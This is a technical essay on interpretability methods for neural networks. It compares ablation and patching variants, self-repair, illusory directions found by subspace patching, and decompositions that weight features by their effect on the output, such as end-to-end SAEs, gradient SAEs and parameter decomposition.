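Mean ablation measures variance times squared sensitivity, which also determines how much a principal component contributes to the variance of the output. The result therefore depends on variance and changes with the inputs, as any share of variance does, and only a fixed-size push isolates sensitivity.

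Squaring matters because the signed effects of mean ablation average to zero in this approximation. In a well-trained model, the linear estimate of the change in loss should also average to about zero. If shrinking a component slightly towards its mean lowered the average loss, training would probably have shrunk it already. The damage from ablation therefore comes mostly from terms the linear approximation leaves out.

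The tests can disagree. Suppose direction P has mean 10, standard deviation 1 and sensitivity 1, while direction Q has mean 0, standard deviation 4 and sensitivity 0.5.

| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 16 |
| Mean ablation | 1 | 4 |
| Resample ablation | 2 | 8 |
| Zero ablation | 101 | 4 |
| Push of size 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Q ranks first by variance, mean ablation and resample ablation, and P ranks first by the other two measures. Patching can favour either, depending on the inputs. If two inputs differ by 2 along P and agree along Q, patching P changes the output by 2 and patching Q changes nothing. If they agree along P and differ by 8 along Q, patching P changes nothing and patching Q changes the output by 4. The massive activations in LLaMA2-13B resemble an extreme version of P, since setting them to zero wrecked the model and setting them to their averages did no harm.

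None of these results is a mistake, but a paper that reports "the effect of ablating" a component without giving the contrast has not fully specified what it measured. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave the contrast, metric and reference distribution implicit.

### Later layers compensate

Northcott mentions that changing a cause usually changes some background conditions too, but sets this aside as a technicality. In a language model, these background changes can hide most of the cause's effect.

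In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured the *direct effect*, which is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. They also measured the *total effect*, which is the change in that score when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation also removes information that later layers use.

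When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often raised the answer's score more than it had before. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score, so a layer that contributed 1.0 would appear to contribute 0.3 when measured by ablation. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused this compensation, but this model was trained without dropout.

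Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in individual attention heads on ordinary text, running Pythia-1B on a million tokens. They defined *self-repair* as the difference between the change in the right token's score and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several models, but the amount varied widely from token to token. It sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so that ablating the head raised the right token's score.

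Some of this repair involves no backup mechanism at all. Ablating a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and every remaining score grows. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, and no other component responds, the change in the right token's score is

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\times \text{score} \;+\; \frac{S}{S'}\times \text{change in direct effect}.$$

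Suppose the score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and ablating the head shrinks the LayerNorm divisor by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. Removing the head's contribution lowers the score by 0.51 and the smaller divisor raises it by 0.30, for a net drop of 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a typical head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as a rough indication. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the divisor shrank on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They recommend either freezing the divisor or avoiding zero ablation.

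Another part comes from a few neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1.0 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the score falls by 0.3. Whether this should count as repair is debatable. The head and the neuron's response together added only 0.3 in the intact model, so the ablation gives the correct net effect. The direct effect of 1.0 would mislead anyone trying to predict what deleting the head would do.

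Self-repair distorts the ranking of components less than it distorts their scores. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large fractional reduction in scores seldom changes which ones a researcher would include in a *circuit*, the set of components that performs a task. But the fraction differs between heads and between prompts, so components near the cut-off can be wrongly included or left out. Some heads seemed to have almost all of their direct effect repaired, so a ranking by ablation would put them near the bottom.

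### Two parts that do the same job

Total repair is a case of redundancy, which philosophers also discuss. In Northcott's 2006 example, Holmes shoots Moriarty, and Watson would have fired if Holmes had not. Holmes's shot has a strength of 1 compared with a world in which nobody shoots, and 0 compared with a world in which Watson shoots instead. Both answers are correct, but a researcher who ablates one of two redundant heads gets only the second.

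The opposite case is a pair of parts that are useless without each other. Northcott considers a plant 145 cm tall that would not have grown at all if either its genes or its environment had been absent. Compared with its absence, each has a strength of 145 cm, and so do the two together. Individual strengths therefore don't have to add up to the joint strength.

Patching can also run the other way. Instead of removing a part from an intact run, a researcher can start from a run on a corrupted input and restore one part to its original value. If the output is 1 when the model works and 0 when it fails, the two experiments give opposite results:

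| Relation between the two parts | Remove one | Remove both | Restore one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing parts one at a time would miss the redundant pair, and restoring them one at a time would miss the pair that must work together. The Shapley value from game theory, which averages each part's effect over the possible orders of removal, gives each part 0.5 in both rows. This divides the credit fairly but doesn't show which row applies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends a pattern of interventions for this kind of reason. Restoring the part should bring the behaviour back, ablating it should destroy the behaviour, and the result should hold on new examples.

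This kind of redundancy occurs in real models. GPT-2 small has heads that copy a name to the end of a sentence, and backup heads in later layers that take over when researchers ablate the first group. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads sometimes copy names on ordinary text too, so backup is not their only role. They also report, though only anecdotally, that some basic kinds of head don't seem to have backups.

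### A patch can activate an unused path

The opposite error is a test that gives a large effect to something the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that this can happen when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component. To patch from input A into input B along a unit vector $v$, they replace the activation $x_B$ with

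$$x_B + (v\cdot x_A - v\cdot x_B)\,v.$$

Their toy network turns a number $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second would have an effect but is always zero, so only the third carries $x$ to the output. Suppose we patch along the direction halfway between the first two, $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The hidden values change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the effect we would expect if $v$ carried $x$, even though the third value has not changed.

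Variance times squared sensitivity is misleading in the same way. The activations vary along $v$ because of the first value, and the output is sensitive to $v$ because of the second, so the product equals the entire variance of the output, which is also the third value's score. In the intact network, the contribution from the perpendicular direction $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ cancels the contribution from $v$. Patching along $v$ alone breaks the cancellation, much as ablating one SAE tile does. Principal components avoid the problem here because their coordinates are uncorrelated, but directions found by other methods may not.

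Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small. In their task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model should supply "Mary". Earlier work had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, that heads in later layers use it, and that the feed-forward block of layer 8 contributes almost nothing. Makelov's team used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the intended way. They applied it to the hidden layer of that block and to the residual stream after it. The scores give the percentage by which each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. A score above 100% means the wrong name was ahead on average.

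| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 124% |
| The trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part of it that later weights read | 14% | 128% |

In the residual stream, the three patches have similar effects. In the feed-forward block, patching the trained direction has a large effect, but patching the whole block slightly helps the model. Much of the direction's effect depends on a part of it that the block's output matrix maps to zero. The hidden layer has 3,072 entries and the output has 768, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on the output, and the search can use the variation in them. The search found a direction with an even larger effect after the researchers replaced the block's weights with random numbers. This is the best evidence that a patch can succeed even when the model has not learned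 to use the direction.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them developed DAS, and they see the result as a discovery about how the network represents things. They say the toy network computes $x - x + x$, and that either copy of $x$ is a legitimate description of it. They also applied the diagnostic test to the third hidden value, which is supposed to be the genuine one, and found that it fails too. The part of $(0,0,1)$ that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along that vector from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the change.

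That figure depends on the vector's length, which is only 0.45. A patch along a vector shrinks with the square of its length, and $0.45^2$ is about 0.2. When the same vector is rescaled to length one, as the definition of a patch requires, it gives hidden values of $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of 5, which is the full effect. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the discrepancy worse. But the supposedly illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because the output weights of a network with a single output read only one direction. The reply is therefore right that the test can't separate the two directions in the toy network, though not for the reason it gives. The drop from 47% to 14% in GPT-2 is more informative, because the output matrix there reads 768 dimensions.

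Wu and colleagues also object that the direction in the feed-forward block made the model prefer the wrong name in only 4% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one alone may be unable to flip the answer. Wu and colleagues' own results illustrate this. A direction trained within any single head of the attention layer never produced the swapped answer, but one trained on the layer's whole output did so about 48% of the time. Wu and colleagues' other objection is that a percentage reduction can look large when the model barely favoured the right name to begin with. Here, however, the right name's average lead corresponded to odds of about 33 to 1, which a 47% reduction brings to roughly 6 to 1.

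Their objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction in that experiment on a single pair of facts, so it may have learned only to produce one particular answer. In the name task, by contrast, they tested directions on new names and sentences. The two sides may have moved closer since. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) cites the 2024 conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper with Geiger, an author of the reply, as a co-author.

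No input to the toy network could produce the patched state $(3,2,1)$. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, checks for such states by measuring how far a patched activation lies from normal ones, relative to the normal variance in each direction, and flags distances above 2. Its documentation cites a 2025 paper which found that some large patch effects come from circuits that the model never reaches on real inputs. The check would catch the toy case, because the second value normally has no variance. Taken literally, though, a threshold of 2 is far too strict, because an ordinary activation in 768 dimensions typically lies about 28 units from the mean on this scale.

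### Where a fact is and where to change it

If causal tests found where a model stores a fact, that should be a good place to edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J had learned. They located each fact with *causal tracing*, a form of patching that restores parts of a corrupted run. In one example, adding noise to the words "Space Needle" lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.92 to 0.001. They then restored the original feed-forward outputs in five neighbouring layers and measured how much of the probability returned. Separately, they used the editing method ROME to write a false answer into the weights of one layer at a time.

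The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the method's default, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

Those percentages are themselves shares of variance and need the same caution as any other. Edits scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation in success for tracing to explain. The layer's huge share presumably reflects the difference between the last layer and the others. But the high scores can't fully explain why tracing added so little. With other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact, the layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The high scores also need explaining, because edits worked in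 layers where tracing had found almost nothing.

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation by showing that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction in a feed-forward block. When they removed the part of that direction that has no effect through the original output matrix, the intervention's success fell below 0.1%. An edit can therefore work by creating a new path through a block that never stored the fact. Hase and colleagues conclude more generally that tracing and editing test different things. In Northcott's terms, tracing contrasts the original value with noise, while editing contrasts it with whatever value would produce a new answer, so a layer that matters little in tracing can matter a great deal in editing.

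### One point on a curve

Lewontin objected that an analysis of variance describes one population and cannot replace the norm of reaction. A single ablation has a similar limit. It compares the output at two values of a component, in one context, with every other part in its usual state. Suppose a coordinate affects a later layer only when it exceeds 2, and the output then changes by the amount above 2. If the coordinate stays between 0 and 2 on ordinary text, zero ablation, mean ablation and a small push all have no effect, but raising it to 5 changes the output by 3. Measuring the whole curve would still leave a limit because, as Northcott notes, a norm of reaction holds for only one set of background conditions.

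How much of the curve researchers can measure for a network depends mainly on cost. As Sharkey and colleagues explain, each intervention usually takes one run of the model. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so the cost on 1,000 prompts from each kind of text is:

| Experiment | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Each head, one replacement value, one kind of text | 144,000 |
| Each head, five values, five kinds of text | 3.6 million |
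| Every pair of heads, one value, one kind of text | 10.3 million |

All three are feasible for a model this small, but they soon become impractical for the units of an SAE. A dictionary with 32,768 learned features has about 537 million pairs, and each pair would have to be tested on every prompt. Even the 144 heads form too many possible groups to test them all.

*Attribution patching* is a faster approximation of patching that uses gradients. One backward pass gives the slope of the output with respect to every component, and multiplying each slope by the proposed change estimates the effect of that patch. Sharkey and colleagues report that such approximations work well in practice. But they extrapolate from a single point, so they would estimate zero effect for the coordinate with the threshold, however large the change. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found the first-order estimate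 unreliable for replacement values far from the original, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* instead adds up the slopes at 32 steps between the original value and the mean. The sum approaches the true effect of mean ablation as the steps get smaller, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. According to the paper, agreement between the two is therefore a mathematical identity, not evidence that anyone has understood the mechanism. For a single component, this method takes more compute than running the ablation, but the 32 slopes would also show whether the effect builds up steadily or arrives all at once.

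A researcher could use gradients to choose a shortlist of parts and measure full curves only for those. But the shortlist could omit redundant parts, whose gradients can be zero for the same reason that removing one of them changes nothing. To find redundant parts, the researcher would have to remove several at once, guided by some idea of which ones might compensate for each other.

Many practical questions don't require the whole curve. Northcott observes that his formula often needs only two cells of a table, while the analysis of variance needs all of them. An engineer who plans to delete a head permanently, to make a model cheaper to run, wants to know how the model will perform without that head on the text it will receive in use. Zero ablation on that text measures this directly, including any self-repair, because it makes the same change the engineer plans to make.

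## Decompositions that weight features by their effect on the output

Ablation tests only the components that a researcher has already identified, often with PCA or an SAE. Several methods therefore use the components' effect on the output to identify them in the first place.

### Rescaling the activations by the gradient

The simplest repair keeps PCA but stretches the activation space first. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output on one input, and average its outer product over many inputs:

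$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[g\,g^\top\right].$$

For several outputs, $G$ is the sum of their matrices. For a direction $u$, $u^\top G\,u$ is the mean squared slope of the output along $u$. *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (Constantine, Dow and Wang, 2013) used this matrix to find the few directions to which an engineering model responds. Multiplying every activation by $G^{1/2}$ stretches the sensitive directions and shrinks the others, so that a small step of a given length in the rescaled space has the same mean squared effect in every direction. PCA then uses the covariance matrix $G^{1/2}\,C\,G^{1/2}$.

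Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 10 along direction A and 2 along direction B, with no correlation between the two. The slope of the output along A is always 0.1. The slope along B is 2 on half of the inputs and −2 on the other half.

| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 100 | 4 |
| Share of variance | 96% | 4% |
| Mean squared slope | 0.01 | 4 |
| Variance after rescaling | 1 | 16 |
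| Share after rescaling | 6% | 94% |

B moves from last place to first. The outer product matters because the slope along B averages to zero, so a plain average of the gradients would give B no weight. The variance matters too, because in a ranking by $G$ alone, a direction with a slope of 5 would come first even if the activations never moved along it.

The rescaled components don't depend on the arbitrary scale of each coordinate. They would be the same if training had made one coordinate 100 times larger and its output weight 100 times smaller. They can also separate overlapping features. Suppose that, for the two features whose directions are 60 degrees apart, one output equals $2f_1$ and another equals $f_2$. Rescaling makes the two directions perpendicular, and the components are then exactly the two features, with variances 4 and 1. If both outputs had the same strength, the variances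 would be equal and PCA could return any rotation of the two features.

But the number of components still cannot exceed the number of dimensions, and each gradient measures the function's slope only at one sampled input. A coordinate that affects the output only above some threshold gets no weight if its value is below that threshold in every sampled input. Constantine and colleagues warn that a sample of gradients may miss the true directions of a function that varies only in a small part of its domain.

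### The local interaction basis

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) applied much the same idea layer by layer, working backwards from the last. They rotate a layer's activations onto the principal components, drop those with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to equal variance. They then compute the slope of every component of the next layer with respect to every component of this one, on many inputs, and use the singular vectors of the resulting matrix as the new directions. Equalizing the variances and then ranking by slope gives the same order as rescaling by slope and then ranking by variance. Each step is a matrix calculation, so the method has no loss function to minimize.

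The method worked on small networks. In five transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, about 14 of the principal components in the middle layer had no apparent effect on later layers, compared with 3 of the new directions. In small image classifiers, the method found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several components. The category explained only 54% of the variance along this direction, so Bushnaq and colleagues also tested the effect of setting each image's coordinate to the average for its true category. This raised the classifier's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%.

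The method mostly failed on language models. In GPT-2 small, the four leading directions tracked a token's position in the text, and the first of them marked the first token. Weighting by effect did not lower the rank of this outlier, presumably because the model's output depends on it. The other directions were generally no easier to interpret than principal components. With either the new basis or principal components, the researchers could delete 80–95% of the connections between components before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis did only slightly better. They suspect that language models have more features than dimensions, which the method assumes is not the case.

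### Training a dictionary to preserve the output

SAEs don't make that assumption, but an ordinary SAE learns only to rebuild activations. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) found that most of the features that such SAEs learned from models of formal languages had no causal effect. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* changed the objective in the same year. An end-to-end SAE puts its reconstruction into the model, runs the remaining layers, and minimizes

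$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y},y) + \varphi\sum_i |z_i| + \beta\sum_{k}\|\hat{x}_k-x_k\|^2.$$

The first term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new next-token probabilities $\hat{y}$ are from the original ones $y$. The second keeps the dictionary's entries sparse. The third compares the activations in each later layer $k$ with the original ones. The plain version omits this term by setting $\beta$ to zero. Neither version penalizes errors at the SAE's own layer.

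Weighting features by their effect on the output changes which ones are worth a place in the dictionary. In an earlier example, a short feature on 1% of tokens reduced reconstruction error ten times as much as a long one on one token in 100,000. Suppose that omitting the common feature raises the loss by 0.001 wherever it is active, and omitting the rare one raises it by 5. Averaged over all tokens, the increases are 0.00001 and 0.00005, so training on the output favours the rare feature by a factor of five.

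At a middle layer of GPT-2 small, three SAEs with similar effects on the loss compared as follows:

| Training | Active entries per token | Features in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The gain required two to three and a half times as much training time. Some of the gain came from dropping distinctions the model barely uses. At a later layer, the largest principal component was almost exactly the outlier direction of the first token. The SAE trained on the output and later layers reconstructed the coordinate along this component almost perfectly on first tokens (a correlation of 0.996) but poorly on all others (0.262). Replacing the coordinate on those other tokens with values from other texts changed the output less than doing the same to any other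 component among the leading 30. The ordinary SAE reconstructed the coordinate accurately on all tokens, and had a cluster of 593 learned features pointing partly away from the component's direction, while the other SAE had two such features. Here the new objective removed a fault of variance ranking without manually excluding the first component.

The main worry is that a reconstruction may produce the right output through computations the model never uses. The plain version's reconstructions were much less accurate than the ordinary SAE's in every later layer, and at the middle layer they were on average only 31% as long as the original activations (excluding first tokens). LayerNorm can keep such shrinkage from affecting the output. Two runs from different random starts also learned quite different features, which suggests that many different dictionaries preserve the output equally well.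 Adding the later layers to the objective brought the errors in those layers close to the ordinary SAE's and made the features more consistent between runs. This is still a compromise, because matching the later activations also means matching any unused structure in them.

### Are the end-to-end features better?

End-to-end SAEs need fewer active entries than ordinary SAEs, but direct comparisons of their features are less favourable. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) compared three SAEs with about 30 active entries each. They moved the activations of GPT-2 small fixed distances along features that were inactive in the text. Features trained only on the output changed the predictions least. Those trained on later layers as well had less effect than ordinary features over short distances, though the gap narrowed over longer ones. Lee and Heimersheim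 suggest that end-to-end features are spread more evenly over all directions, and so resemble random directions more.

This doesn't contradict the original results. A perturbation of fixed size measures only how sensitive the output is, while end-to-end training optimizes the whole dictionary's effect on the output, at whatever magnitudes its features take. An SAE can therefore preserve the output with few features even if the output isn't unusually sensitive to any of them. Lee and Heimersheim also note that the three SAEs differed in how well they preserved the output.

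A later comparison, Karvonen's *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), used a larger model, training SAEs with about 65,000 features on Gemma-2-2B. The end-to-end SAEs had similar losses to SAEs that switched to a mixed objective only for the last 5% of training, but they scored notably lower on several SAEBench tests, including feature absorption and the causal editing of facts about cities. Two more of these tests check whether removing a few features removes one concept. Chanin has since advised against that kind of test, but the absorption and editing results are harder to dismiss. Karvonen tentatively attributes the lower scores to the fact that end-to-end training cannot shuffle activations from different texts together. He also allows that the end-to-end features may be truer to the model but harder to interpret.

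The short final stage closed 20–50% of the gap in loss between the ordinary SAE and the intact model. More than half of this benefit came from a rank-two correction to the SAE's weights, which is too simple to amount to a new set of features. A good part of the improvement in loss from end-to-end training therefore probably comes from repairing one systematic error, and a lower loss is weak evidence that an SAE has found more of the model's own features.

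### Using gradients to choose the active features

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, kept reconstruction error as the loss but changed the rule that decides which entries are active. Their starting point was a measurement on GPT-2, where the effect of an equally long push could vary by up to a factor of 1,000 depending on its direction. An ordinary TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest entries. A gradient SAE keeps the $k$ entries with the highest

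$$z_i\left(1 + \beta\,|d_i\cdot g|\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the entry's column and $g$ is the gradient of the loss at this activation. Suppose one entry has the value 5 and a slope of 0.00001, and another has the value 2 and a slope of 0.00006. With $\beta = 100{,}000$, the setting that Olmo and colleagues used, their scores are 10 and 14, so the smaller entry wins. Only the chosen entries learn from each example, so the dictionary shifts towards directions that affect the loss.

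In GPT-2 small, gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and raised the loss slightly less. They differed more in steering. Adding a gradient SAE feature's direction to the activations raised the probability of the tokens it pointed towards by, on average, over five times as much as adding a TopK feature's direction. The strongest features in the two dictionaries were about equally strong, but the gradient SAE had fewer features with no effect. Human raters found both kinds similarly easy to interpret.

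The steering test measures only the tokens that a direction favours through the output matrix, so it would give a low score to a feature that works through LayerNorm, as entropy neurons do. The selection rule uses the language model's loss, which depends on the token that came next, so which features count as active depends partly on a token the model has not yet received. Olmo and colleagues also suggest that models may be insensitive to small changes around a normal activation, in which case the local gradient would be a poor guide to the effect of larger changes. And since the decomposition is still trained on reconstruction error, a rare feature still has little influence on training.

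### Searching for one specified variable

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which came up in the dispute over patching single directions, starts from a hypothesis about the computation instead of building a whole dictionary. Suppose a model adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it first adds the leading two and stores their sum. On 2 + 3 + 4 the stored sum would be 5, and on 1 + 1 + 5 it would be 2. Moving the first run's sum into the second should give 5 + 5 = 10, which is the answer to neither problem. DAS looks for a set of perpendicular directions, the columns of $U$, for which the exchange

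$$x_B + UU^\top(x_A-x_B)$$

has this result. Its loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the predicted answer, averaged over many pairs of inputs.

This loss doesn't depend on variance, so DAS can find a low-variance variable. However, the exchange can change an activation along $U$ only by as much as real inputs differ there. DAS identifies only a subspace, not the individual directions within it, and it can't discover a variable that nobody has proposed. It is also powerful enough to find a path that the model doesn't use, as it did in the feed-forward block with random weights. A hypothesis is better supported if the subspace works on new kinds of input and if exchanging the whole component has a similar effect.

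In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) compared simpler ways to find a direction for one concept, on 15 tasks and ten language models. For gender, for example, they took sentences in which either "she" or "he" could come next. They measured how this choice changed the activations, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, or the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and averaged the differences. They also trained a small encoder and decoder, connected by a single number, to predict each kind of difference while minimizing squared error. Then they scored each feature on how well it detected the concept and how well it changed the model's behaviour.

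In the clearest comparison across models of reading a property and controlling it, directions from activations were best at detection, and directions from gradients were best at intervention. Using activation gradients captured most of the improvement without editing the weights. Features from pretrained SAEs did much worse than the gradient methods at intervention.

The gradient direction's success in intervention tests doesn't show that the model uses it. The gradient is by definition the direction that changes the loss fastest, so these tests favor it. In the toy network from the dispute over patching, the output is twice the second hidden value plus the third, and the second is always zero. The gradient is $(0,2,1)$, with four fifths of its squared length on a value that never varies. Moving the activations along it changes the output very effectively, but no ordinary input moves them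 in that direction.

### Splitting the weights

All these methods describe activations, which contain patterns from the data that the model may never use. Parameter decomposition splits up the weights instead. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires that the parts add up to the original weights, that as few as possible be needed on any one input, and that each be simple.

The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, made each part as large as the whole network. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that this version used attribution scores to choose a few parts for each example and trained the parts to work when only the chosen ones were active. The stochastic version saves memory by making each part a rank-one matrix $u_c v_c^\top$, which reads from one direction and writes to another. It also trains a separate network to predict how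 necessary each part is on each token.

In toy models with known mechanisms, these methods recovered mechanisms that several neurons or heads shared, that overlapped in the same activation space, or that needed more than one dimension. They also found the induction heads in a small transformer trained on a toy copying task. (An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.)

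Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then decomposed a full language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small. They write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever the parts leave over. If the predicted importance of part $c$ on some token is $q_c$, between 0 and 1, they may multiply the part by any number $m_c$ from $q_c$ to 1, and the output should hardly change. A part with importance 1 must stay as it is, and a part with importance 0 can go entirely. The loss has five terms,

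$$\beta_1\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{worst}} + \beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3\sum_c q_c^{\,p} + \beta_4 F + \beta_5\|\Delta\|^2.$$

The first two terms measure how much the output changes when the multipliers are chosen by an adversarial search or at random. The third keeps the importances low, the fourth penalizes parts that are important on many tokens, and the last keeps the remainder small.

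Allowing any combination of removals deals with two problems of ordinary ablation. If two parts cancel each other, both must count as important, because removing only one changes the output. If two parts are redundant, at least one must count as important, though the choice of which one may still be arbitrary.

The decomposition used about 10,000 parts overall, and on average only 205 of them on any one token. It preserved the model's behaviour imperfectly:

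| What the researchers ran | Loss | Training compute needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random multipliers | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

Removing everything that the method marks as unimportant leaves a model about as good as one that had finished an eighth of its training. Adversarially chosen multipliers did far more damage, with a KL divergence from the original output of 0.8 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160, so not every combination of unimportant parts can be removed. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search would be undesirable. They also saw signs that some parts combined two unrelated computations, one for positive and one for negative inputs. In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team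 calls the approach more or less ready for larger models, but this has not yet been shown.

The researchers compared the parts with *transcoders*, sparse dictionaries trained to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. With each method trained in its usual way, parameter decomposition raised the loss less at the same sparsity, under three ways of counting active units. This consistent lead disappeared when the researchers trained both on matching objectives, although the transcoders did worse when tested on an objective they weren't trained on. Much of the original lead seems to have come from training on the model's output, which transcoders can do too. The stronger argument for parameter decomposition is that it also covers attention layers, where the parts often spanned several heads, and that the parts are pieces of the model itself. The researchers edited these pieces by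 hand to change how the model predicts words about emotions.

### The choice of inputs still matters

Like variance, an effect on the output is an average over inputs. *A probabilistic framework for approximating functions in active subspaces* (2018) stresses that the matrix $G$ weights each sensitivity by the probability of the input. If French text becomes rarer in the sample, directions that matter only for French lose weight in both $G$ and $C$, so a product of the two can fall because both factors shrink.

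End-to-end SAEs average the KL divergence over their training text, and gradient SAEs average the reconstruction error. DAS and the methods that Drechsel and Herbold tested depend on pairs of inputs that someone wrote or selected. Parameter decomposition also learns its importances from text, so a mechanism that no training text activates would have an importance of zero, even if its effect were dangerous. But the parts and the remainder add up to the original weights, so the mechanism's weights are still somewhere in the sum. An SAE, by contrast, can leave a feature out of its reconstruction entirely. Someone who later found an input that triggers the mechanism could search the parts and the remainder for what that input activates.

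Researchers can also add examples of a known trigger to the sample. If the trigger occurs on one token in 100,000, raising that to one in 1,000 makes it count a hundred times as much in any of these averages. This also helps SAEs trained on reconstruction, but a method that weights features by their effect needs fewer added examples when the feature is small and its effect is large.

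## When the share of variance is a good guide

Ranking features by variance sometimes gives the same order as ranking them by effect. In those cases, PCA and ordinary SAEs are the better choice because they need only a sample of activations, whereas weighting features by their effect requires gradients, extra training or a hypothesis about what to look for.

### What a small reconstruction error guarantees

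The best general argument for variance starts from perfect reconstruction. If $\hat{x}$ equals $x$ on every input, the later layers receive exactly what they would have received anyway, and the model's behaviour can't change. A small error is also safe if the output responds smoothly. Suppose that a step of length one in the activation never changes the output $f$ by more than $L$. Then

$$\|f(x)-f(\hat{x})\| \le L\,\|x-\hat{x}\|,$$

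and squaring and averaging over inputs gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(\hat{x})\|^2 \le L^2 \times \mathrm{FVU} \times \mathrm{tr}(C).$$

The guarantee covers every feature in the layer, including unidentified ones. PCA also minimizes the right-hand side over all choices of $k$ directions. So keeping the directions with the most variance is a sensible default for a researcher who doesn't know which directions the output depends on.

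The trouble is that $L$ describes the most sensitive direction on the most sensitive input. In the earlier two-component example, the components had standard deviations of 10 and 1 and output weights of 0.1 and 3, so $L$ is about 3. Dropping one component or the other gives:

| | Drop component 1 | Drop component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical reconstruction error | 10 | 1 |
| Typical output change that the bound permits | 30 | 3 |
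| Typical output change that occurs | 1 | 3 |

The bound is exact for component 2 but thirty times too high for component 1, so it ranks them in the wrong order. Because it multiplies every standard deviation by the same $L$, it always gives the same ranking as variance. The output here has a standard deviation of 3.2, and the bound guarantees that 99% of the output variance is preserved only if a reconstruction explains 99.99% of the activation variance.

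In a real network the gap is usually wider. An error spread evenly over 768 directions typically moves a single linear score by $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 1/28, of what the bound permits. Depth can widen the gap further. If each of ten remaining blocks can at most double a difference, $L$ could be as high as 1,024, even if no real input comes near that. The bound is therefore useful mainly when a reconstruction is nearly perfect.

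### When the two rankings agree

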